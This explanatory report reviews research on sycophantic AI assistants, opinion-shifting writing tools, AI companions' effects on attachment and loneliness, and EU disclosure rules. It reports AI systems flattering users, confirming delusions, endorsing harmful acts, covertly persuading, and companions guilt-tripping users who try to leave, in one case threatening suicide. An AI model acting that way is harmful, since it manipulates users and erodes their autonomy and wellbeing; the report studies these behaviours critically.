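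It is less clear how much of today's sycophancy comes from preference models. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the assistant excessively flattering, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, they found it did not strongly favour or discourage disempowering answers, such as those that make a moral judgement on the user's behalf. An AI model wrote 360 requests designed to elicit such answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 answers to each, and the preference model selected the one it scored highest. Adding more answers barely changed how often it selected a disempowering one. The test could have missed a modest effect, because full training optimises more strongly for the preference model's scores than selecting from 32 answers does, and the AI model that graded the answers was inconsistent.

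### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time and the models did so 48 percent more. The paper seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 percent. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The Decoder quotes a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable", while the top human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home.

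The third set of requests described harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the acts in 47 percent of the answers that explicitly took a side. A typical model took a side in about a fifth of its answers, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the acts. The Reddit comparison is also slightly biased against the models, because the researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned, so a model could differ from those readers only by being more lenient. The result still held when online workers judged the posts instead. All 11 models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current assistants.

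The researchers then ran three randomised experiments to see how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be at fault in a conflict, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a supportive or critical chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table shows how the supportive replies changed participants' ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical ones.

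| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The live chat is the most realistic test and has the smallest effects. Certainty rose by 25 percent, and willingness to apologise or make amends fell by 10 percent. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

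People still preferred the supportive version. They rated its answers 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and trusted it more. In the first experiment and the live chat, they were also 13 percent more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Many described the supportive version as "objective" or "fair". Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no difference to how people judged the conflict, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a person instead of an AI.

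The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral adviser. The researchers compared support only with criticism because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from support making people surer and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. In the live chat, nobody else had judged the conflict, so some participants who became more certain may have been right. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check who later apologised.

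### Writing assistants with a slant

Sycophancy strengthens views people already hold, but an assistant can also move them towards views they didn't hold. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The assistant's slant affected what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the bias and the researchers found a similar effect with a second topic.

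Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues have since run two more experiments. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be able to vote. Some wrote alone, while others saw slanted suggestions as they typed. The suggestions moved people's opinions towards the assistant's position, and Scientific American reports that even people who accepted none of the suggested text shifted. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't help.

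The suggestions also had a stronger effect than giving people ready-made arguments, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One explanation is that people who use the suggestions argue for the view themselves, which can change their minds. But this can't fully explain the shift among people who accepted no text. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found that people with an AI assistant often start by evaluating its suggestions, and then write in response to them. The assistant may therefore influence which considerations come to mind, even if the writer rejects its sentences.

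The writers in that study felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Such covert influence is harder to resist than a newspaper editorial, which readers expect to take a side.

The effect's importance outside experiments is uncertain. Naaman told Science News that swaying only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could change the outcome of an election. But the doubts about biased search rankings also apply here, because the researchers deliberately slanted their assistants and the shift would have to last until election day.

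### What happens in real conversations

Anthropic's study of Claude conversations gives a better idea of how often such problems arise in everyday use. An AI model classified the conversations, rating three kinds of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table summarises the moderate and severe ratings.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude supports a questionable belief or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up facts |
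| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude |
| Actions | The user hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Severe cases of each kind appeared in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations, and distorted beliefs were the most common. At the rate found for distorted beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of them, though other chatbots may have quite different rates.

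When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them and seldom by inventing facts. In some conversations, users who thought they were under surveillance mentioned technical glitches or coincidences, and Claude treated these as proof. Most conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs became more extreme because users built on each confirmation.

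In conversations about values, users often asked Claude to judge a partner or relative. Claude sometimes called the person "toxic" or "narcissistic", though it had heard only one side. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. In conversations about actions, the most common pattern was that Claude wrote complete messages, especially about relationships, and users seemed to send them unchanged.

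The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, and found them in 0.048 percent of conversations. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people they suspected of conspiring against them, and most still held the belief. Users gave these conversations more positive ratings than average, but gave far fewer positive ratings to conversations in which they had done something they later felt went against their values. Ratings therefore help least when users haven't realised that anything is wrong, and training on them could reward the assistant for reinforcing a delusion.

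In conversations that users rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems or to rate such conversations. The absolute figures are also uncertain. The AI model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Because these cases are rare, a few mistakes could change the totals a lot.

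### Testing whether assistants support agency

Researchers can also give many assistants the same requests and compare their answers. Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark, HumanAgencyBench, does this for the six kinds of behaviour in the table. The scores are averages across 20 assistants.

| Behaviour | Simulated request | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8% |
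| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of money or another conventional benefit | 41.6% |
| Correcting misinformation | Contains one false claim among many facts | 30.7% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |

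Each answer starts with ten points, and an AI grader deducts points for listed faults. In one test, a student asks why a measure of how well a statistical model fits keeps falling, but doesn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested a small experiment the student could try, and got ten points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the reason and got zero. It lost seven points for giving the complete answer and the rest for other faults, such as including no guiding questions.

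The low score for correcting misinformation is the closest thing to a measure of sycophancy. Assistants typically neither repeated the false claim nor pointed it out. If an assistant politely leaves a user's mistake uncorrected, the user may act on it.

More capable assistants did not consistently score higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21 percent for maintaining social boundaries, while its predecessor, Gemini 2 Flash, scored 58 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 49 percent for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 3.5 percent for the company's GPT-4.1. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta tended to do better at respecting unusual values. A likely reason is that an assistant can respect a user's values by following instructions, but correcting a mistake or declining to make a decision may require going against what the user seems to want.

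Good behaviour was also fragile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the best at asking clarifying questions, but its score fell after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit. Developers have since replaced these models, so the specific results are out of date. The scoring is also debatable. The researchers had 468 people grade some of the answers, and the AI grader agreed with their average more closely than individual people agreed with each other. It therefore reflects typical opinion fairly well, but that opinion may be wrong about what helps people in the long run.

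### What OpenAI now promises

OpenAI has made human agency one of the five core values in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The others are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes supporting agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

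OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relays a Reuters report. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

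Sycophancy produces many difficult cases because faithfulness to a user's intent can conflict with supporting their agency. If a user describes a quarrel and asks, "Was I right?", the first may favour a direct answer, while the second may favour helping them think it through. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it wants models to follow applicable instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. An assistant needs a good reason to override a user's request in order to protect the user's autonomy.

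### When agreement is support

Agreement isn't always sycophantic. A woman who has decided to leave a violent husband and asks for help with the practical steps doesn't need to be reminded to consider his point of view. People also seek encouragement from friends without expecting a balanced assessment, and an assistant that keeps challenging its users may be paternalistic as well as annoying. Sharma and colleagues share part of this concern, arguing that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them, even when the aim is to help.

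The critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments made people less certain that they were right and more willing to apologise. These look like improvements, but the chatbot produced them by telling people that they had behaved badly, and Sharma and colleagues treat relying on an AI for moral verdicts as a risk in itself. An assistant that avoids sycophancy by always passing judgement may leave users with too little judgement of their own.

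The conflict is easier to resolve for facts than for values. Someone who wrongly believes that their neighbours are spying on them may welcome agreement, but false beliefs make it harder for people to act on their own values, so correcting them usually supports autonomy. Disagreement can also change beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, published in 2024, in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Sharma and colleagues think that in an acute crisis, the user's immediate safety should come before their autonomy.

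In personal conflicts, an assistant could ask how the other person might see the situation and let the user judge who is right. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may partly explain why people became less willing to make amends. They didn't test a reply that offered this perspective without criticising the user, so nobody knows whether it would have the same benefits or whether people would like it enough to come back.

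Comfort is also a benefit, but the evidence that AI advice makes people's lives better is weak. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their wellbeing did not improve as a result. Someone who asks for encouragement and gets it has at least received what they chose. The case against sycophancy is stronger when someone asks for an honest opinion and gets their own opinion back, because they may act on it more confidently, thinking that somebody else has checked it.

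## How AI companions create attachment

A flattering assistant can make a single conversation more pleasant. An AI companion also gives users a reason to return, because it seems to know them and care whether they come back. Some people use apps built for companionship, such as Replika or Character.AI, while others treat a general assistant such as ChatGPT as a friend or partner.

### Who uses companions and why

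In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. About 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one too. In most countries, these users were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or low one, though almost half of Australian users rated it highly, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

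*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, conducted before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. They mostly used general assistants, not dedicated companion apps.

Romantic use is less common but not rare. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15 percent of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Chen and Hiniker also interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. They had turned to AI because they lacked support from others, were under pressure in daily life or wanted to explore fantasies,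 and some had seen influencers recommend it. Younger users give similar reasons for using chatbots. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most American children say they use them for homework help and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

### Relief from loneliness

Talking to an AI companion can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues in which a conversation with a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. People who used a companion every day for a week got some relief each time, but the benefit did not build up.

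Even one evening of relief is worthwhile. But a stranger is a low standard to compare an AI companion with, because people who want company usually hope for someone who will remember them and might visit.

Evidence of deeper benefits is weaker. De Freitas cites a study in which 3 percent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. If they are right, that is an enormous benefit, but the study relied on their own judgement of what would have happened without it. He also cites a six-week study in which students who used a companion designed for wellness felt better and more connected to their university than students without the app. The students with the companion knew it was meant to help, which may have made them more positive.

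### Attachment and dependence

Psychologists first developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their carers. It describes how people relate to someone they rely on for security. They try to stay close to that person, feel distress at separation, turn to them for comfort and gain confidence from the relationship to do other things. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four patterns, though he considers the evidence for the last one tentative.

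He and his colleagues asked Replika users how close they felt to their companion and to various people. Users felt closer to the companion than to anyone except close family. ChatGPT users who answered similar questions rated their relationship with the assistant as less close than every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, though less than the death of a pet.

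Some users have felt a loss when a company changed the AI they used. When Replika's maker removed its erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder, and more of the posts described the companion's personality as gone. ChatGPT users reacted similarly but less strongly when OpenAI moved to GPT-5.

A user can be attached to a companion, and miss it during an outage, without being emotionally dependent on it. Emotional dependence is a strong need for contact with a chatbot that the user finds hard to regulate. A user who decides to stop at midnight but is still typing at three, night after night, has a problem with self-regulation, and therefore with autonomy. Researchers need to follow people over time to find out whether companions cause dependence.

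### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues based the most informative trial so far on a distinction between liking (the pleasure an experience gives) and wanting (the drive to seek or continue it). The two usually go together, but a smoker can enjoy cigarettes less than before and still crave them just as much.

The researchers needed a chatbot whose warmth they could adjust precisely. They built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 in three steps:

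1. They had AI models write thousands of paired replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings and life experiences or showing personal interest in the user, while the other was cool and formal.
2. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained an extra list, called a steering vector, that makes warm replies more likely when the software adds it to the model's own numbers and less likely when the software subtracts it.
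3. They multiplied the vector by a number, λ, to set the dose. The warmest chatbot had a λ of 1, the coldest had a λ of −1, and at 0 the model behaved as usual.

This method is harder for users to override than written instructions. In simulated tests, chatbots with written instructions changed their manner when a user asked them to act more like a friend or a tool, while the steered model barely changed.

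The study included two trials with 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot with one of five levels of warmth, with or without a memory of earlier conversations, and to discuss either personal topics or British policy debates.

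The table compares the two warmer settings with the two colder ones in the month-long trial. All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average effect of warmth | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Advantage did not clearly change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with warmth |
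| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, slightly faster with warmth |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Appeal ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the warm chatbots' advantage shrank by about 7 points between the first conversation and the twentieth. A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings of single conversations would overestimate how much people will enjoy its warmth a month later.

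Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth level (λ) of about 0.5, and people liked the warmest chatbot less. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models had become warmer over time. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28, so companies were already approaching the level with the strongest effects.

The evidence that warmth increases wanting is good because the researchers assigned warmth at random. The rise in sadness over the month is harder to interpret because it came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot and finish a paid study that nearly all of them had enjoyed. Finishing the study can't explain why people with warm chatbots felt sadder than people with cold ones, since the study ended for both groups.

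At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the single-session trial. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, and some of those who said goodbye had been talking to the coldest chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues also tracked each person's ratings and found that about 23 percent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of developing dependence. Random variation in people's answers would produce some cases like this, so the difference between the assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When warm conversations about personal matters were compared with cold ones about policy, it was one more for every 11. The pattern is an early warning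 sign rather than a clinical diagnosis, and the trial did not test whether people could stop.

### No lasting benefit from warmth

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The warm chatbots briefly improved people's mood more than the cold ones did, but this effect faded over the weeks. By the end, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, and the trial was large enough that a true difference of more than 0.05 is unlikely. The trial found no clear difference in social health either.

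People who talked about personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But after a month of personal conversations, people did about as well as those who had only a single session, and people who debated policy did somewhat better, so the personal conversations may not have done harm. The comparison with the single-session group is less reliable because people were not randomly assigned to a month or a single session.

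These results are strong evidence that extra warmth did not improve people's wellbeing over a month. They are weaker evidence that talking to a chatbot has no benefit at all, since everyone in the study talked to one. The participants were ordinary adults who were paid to take part, and people who seek out a companion because they are isolated might benefit more or suffer more. In separate tests, making the model warmer by steering it towards relationships also made it much more sycophantic, so some of the effects may come from the chatbot agreeing with people rather than seeming to care about them.

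### Compared with ChatGPT, word games and a stranger

Other trials seem to disagree about loneliness partly because they compare companions with different things.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games such as Wordle. De Freitas describes a third trial, by Li, Folk and colleagues, in which people exchanged daily texts with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen person.

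| Trial | Length | Compared with | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder version of the same chatbot | No clear effect on social health, which includes loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other topics, or text instead of voice | Differences of up to 0.04 points on a 4-point scale |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | None detected |
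| Li and colleagues | Daily texting over time | A random human peer | Chatbot reduced loneliness less |

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness and time spent socialising both fell slightly across all the groups. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. The differences between groups were tiny, since a gap of 0.04 points is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. After the researchers accounted for time spent with the chatbot, people who used the expressive voice were less emotionally dependent than people who typed, by about 0.15 standard deviations, though the advantages of voice tended to disappear among heavy users.

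The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so few can have felt a strong urge to keep talking. But one participant averaged almost 28 minutes a day, and we can learn little about such heavy users from averages across the whole group.

Guingrich and Graziano compared using Replika with playing word games, which is a better comparison for judging whether a companion helps or harms people overall. Replika had no detectable effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But only 155 people finished the trial, and a trial that small could easily miss an effect below about 0.45 standard deviations. The result rules out a dramatic change in the average user after three weeks, but not a change as large as those researchers have measured when people leave Facebook.

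People who saw Replika as more humanlike believed it had done more to improve their relationships, but their social health scores were no different. They may have noticed an improvement the questionnaire didn't detect, or they may have been wrong. People also attributed minds to the word games, so this tendency is not unique to companions.

The trial by Li and colleagues suggests that human contact offers something a chatbot doesn't, but the comparison wasn't perfectly fair. People in the human group had briefly met their partner in person, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Lonely people usually don't have a friendly stranger who has agreed to text them every day, so a chatbot could still help them even though a person would help more.

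Based on these trials, short-term relief is credible, and large average effects over a month, whether good or bad, are unlikely. No trial has followed people through years of use.

### Why lonely people use companions more

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that chatbots make people lonely.

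Suppose that 300 in every 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones use an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the rest. Then 150 of the 325 users are lonely (46 percent), but only 150 of the 675 non-users (22 percent), even though companions have had no effect on loneliness. If companions then cured the loneliness of 30 users, the figure for users would fall to 37 percent, still far above the figure for non-users. A survey would link companion use to loneliness even though companions had reduced it.

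The link could equally reflect real harm, if people who spend their evenings with a chatbot stop seeing their friends. Or something else could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use, such as a move to a new town that leaves a teenager lonely and with more free time. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell from their findings which explanation is right.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. The trial therefore can't establish whether heavy use caused loneliness, because someone who had a bad month may have talked more as a result. Following the same people for longer would show whether heavy use comes before or after loneliness, but a divorce or an illness could still cause both. The best test would randomly offer some existing heavy users help to cut down and compare them with those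 who weren't offered it.

### Making it hard to say goodbye

Some companions respond to a goodbye by discouraging the user from leaving. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation at this point. One reply was "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described the character grabbing the user's wrist to stop them from going. In an experiment with members of the public, such replies made people stay longer.

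De Freitas thinks these replies exploit the urge to look after others. A user attached to a companion already gives up some comfort by leaving. If the companion also appears hurt, leaving feels like abandoning someone in need. He predicts that guilt-inducing replies will work best on people who are already attached, and that users who feel responsible for a companion will be more likely to neglect other people. Nobody has tested these predictions, but doing so would help distinguish his explanation from simpler ones, such as curiosity or politeness.

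Making users feel guilty about leaving can work even though they know the character is software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this knowledge may not stop people from responding to fluent language as though it came from a mind. Autoplay is similar in that respect, but the guilt is harder to defend because the character's distress is simulated and the user had already clearly decided to leave.

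Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. The study found that companions coaxed users into continuing, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. Some started unwanted sexual exchanges or begged for love. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion threatened suicide.

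The study shows that these things happen but not how often. The researchers recruited partly from online communities and among people who had posted about their relationships, and such people may have had unusually intense experiences. It is also unclear how much of this behaviour companies intended. The researchers describe it as the product of design, but six of the 16 participants had formed their relationship with a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. A language model trained on romantic fiction could act like a desperate lover without anyone at the company having planned it. The effect on the user is the same either way, but unplanned behaviour would be harder to stop because the company would have to find it and train it away.

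A companion can be hard to leave even if it doesn't plead with the user to stay. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that relationships with AI have no natural end. Human friends move away, marry or drift apart, but a companion is available for as long as its maker runs the service. The paper quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to their companion if they could no longer talk to it. One possible remedy is a built-in ending, like the one in Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Some well-cared-for Tamagotchis found a partner and left home, so their owners could stop playing without feeling that they had killed their pets.

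### Companions that write first

Most chatbots reply only after the user writes. Newer companions can also send unprompted messages, which removes one of the moments when a user decides whether to talk.

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined the code of 12 open-source projects for AI agents, including companions and ordinary assistants. In a typical companion, a timer runs the language model while the user is away. The model then selects an action: revising its notes about the user, writing about the companion's imaginary day or sending a message. Assistants use the same mechanism, but mainly to keep track of tasks, so one might message the user because a deadline is close. A companion may send a message apparently for the sake of the relationship alone.

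The systems also differ in what happens when the user says no. Suppose someone asks a companion not to write until the weekend. If the code enforces the limit, no message can go out. If the limit is only an instruction to the language model, the model may write anyway because the user sounded upset. Users can't tell from the conversation which kind of limit they have. Companions also tended to record refusals as part of the history of the relationship.

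Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described them as romantic partners. The women had set up the timers themselves and understood how they worked, yet still felt that the companion had chosen to write. They could change the settings, so they had more control than users of a commercial app. The study didn't look at commercial products or run the software, and nobody has measured whether unprompted messages make people more dependent.

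### Relationships that people choose

Some people value their relationships with AI companions, know they are talking to software and would choose these relationships again. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker report that their participants felt better, had fewer symptoms of mental illness and had learned social skills. Some had become more confident about waiting for a human partner who would treat them well. Users may not share an outsider's view that such a relationship is worthless because the software feels nothing. People love novels and pets without expecting the reciprocity they want from a spouse. Respect for autonomy normally means letting adults decide which attachments are worth having.

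The same participants described the relationship as a drug they could not quit, and said it had left them less interested in romance with people. Four of the 16 suggested that their companion might one day exist beyond the digital world, perhaps in an afterlife. These are a few people's own accounts, so they don't establish how companions benefit or harm users in general. But they do show that a person can value a relationship and still find it hard to control.

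Someone with an AI companion who has lost interest in dating may have discovered what they prefer, or may have stopped wanting a relationship because it seemed out of reach. It would help to know whether they would still want the companion if human company were easier to find, and whether they could go a month without it if they decided to.

Growing attachment isn't a bad sign in itself. Kirk and colleagues note that in healthy human relationships, too, the early excitement fades while attachment deepens. They were worried because people felt less understood by the chatbot over time, even as they became sadder about losing it. De Freitas also thinks attachment can be good for people. He would keep companions reliable and kind, but stop them from using guilt and simulated distress. People who want the relationship could still have it and, if his account is right, would lose little that they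 value.

Even a user who is happy with a companion depends on a company that can change the companion's personality overnight or shut it down. A human partner can also change or leave, but one software update can affect millions of users at once. This dependence makes it harder to protect users, because an abrupt restriction can itself cause distress. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants came into conflict with their companions when new safety rules interrupted the relationship, and the Replika users who grieved did so after the company removed a feature.

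## Whether telling users about the AI protects them

Many people who become attached to an AI companion know that it is software. Lawmakers have still made disclosure one of their main safeguards for AI products, partly because it is cheap and leaves people free to choose. Disclosure protects users only if they notice the information, understand it, can act on it, and do so.

People use the word "transparency" for four different measures. The table shows how each is supposed to help and where it most often fails.

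| Measure | Example | Intended effect | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the AI | A banner saying that a chatbot isn't human | Users trust it less or keep their distance | Most users know already |
| Explaining an output | A note on why a video appeared in a feed | Users adjust the feed or reject a bad answer | The explanation is vague, or users can't change anything |
| Labelling content or intent | A notice that a chatbot is campaigning for a policy | Users allow for one-sided arguments | The label gives the source but not the purpose |
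| Opening data to researchers | Access to records of what a feed showed people | Researchers find problems, and companies or regulators fix them | Companies withhold data, or nobody acts on the findings |

### What European law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes an exception for cases where this is obvious from the circumstances. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, providers must tell users this by their first interaction, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for breaches. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the scope of these duties but aren't legally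 binding.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this duty has applied to older systems since a grace period ended on December 2. The mark helps readers only if a website or app turns it into a visible label.

The exception for obvious cases is sensible, but it means the duty to identify a chatbot matters mainly where somebody might mistake it for a person. Someone who deliberately downloaded a companion app learns nothing from being told it's an AI. The duty also doesn't require disclosure of what the chatbot is designed to achieve.

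### Labels on persuasive messages

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist an argument when they know that an AI wrote it. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

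On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and a true difference of more than about 2 points is unlikely. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it. Among those who saw no label, only 31 percent thought an AI had written the message, and 39 percent thought a person had. The label therefore gave many readers new information without detectably changing how much the message persuaded them.

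This may have been reasonable. The messages relied on evidence, the researchers had corrected their factual errors, and whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on whether an AI wrote it. The four policies were also not widely discussed, so few readers had firm views on them. People might react differently to an AI that tells emotional stories or argues about an issue they care deeply about.

Earlier experiments seemed more favourable to labels. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human one. But people can call an argument unconvincing and still move towards its conclusion, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings of a political message don't reliably show how persuasive it is. The label's design may matter too, since *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence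 That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that wording, placement and appearance change how people interpret it.

### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

A label that reveals the purpose of a conversation works better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran an experiment with 1,500 British adults in the last week of July, just before the AI Act's disclosure duty began. Participants gave their view on one of 60 policies, then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for it with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

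One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, based on the EU's design. A third saw the same label plus a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
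| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label failed even though it was easy to understand and nearly 98 percent of the people who saw it remembered it afterwards. It added nothing to what people knew, since at least 98 percent of every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had talked to an AI. Almost a third of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

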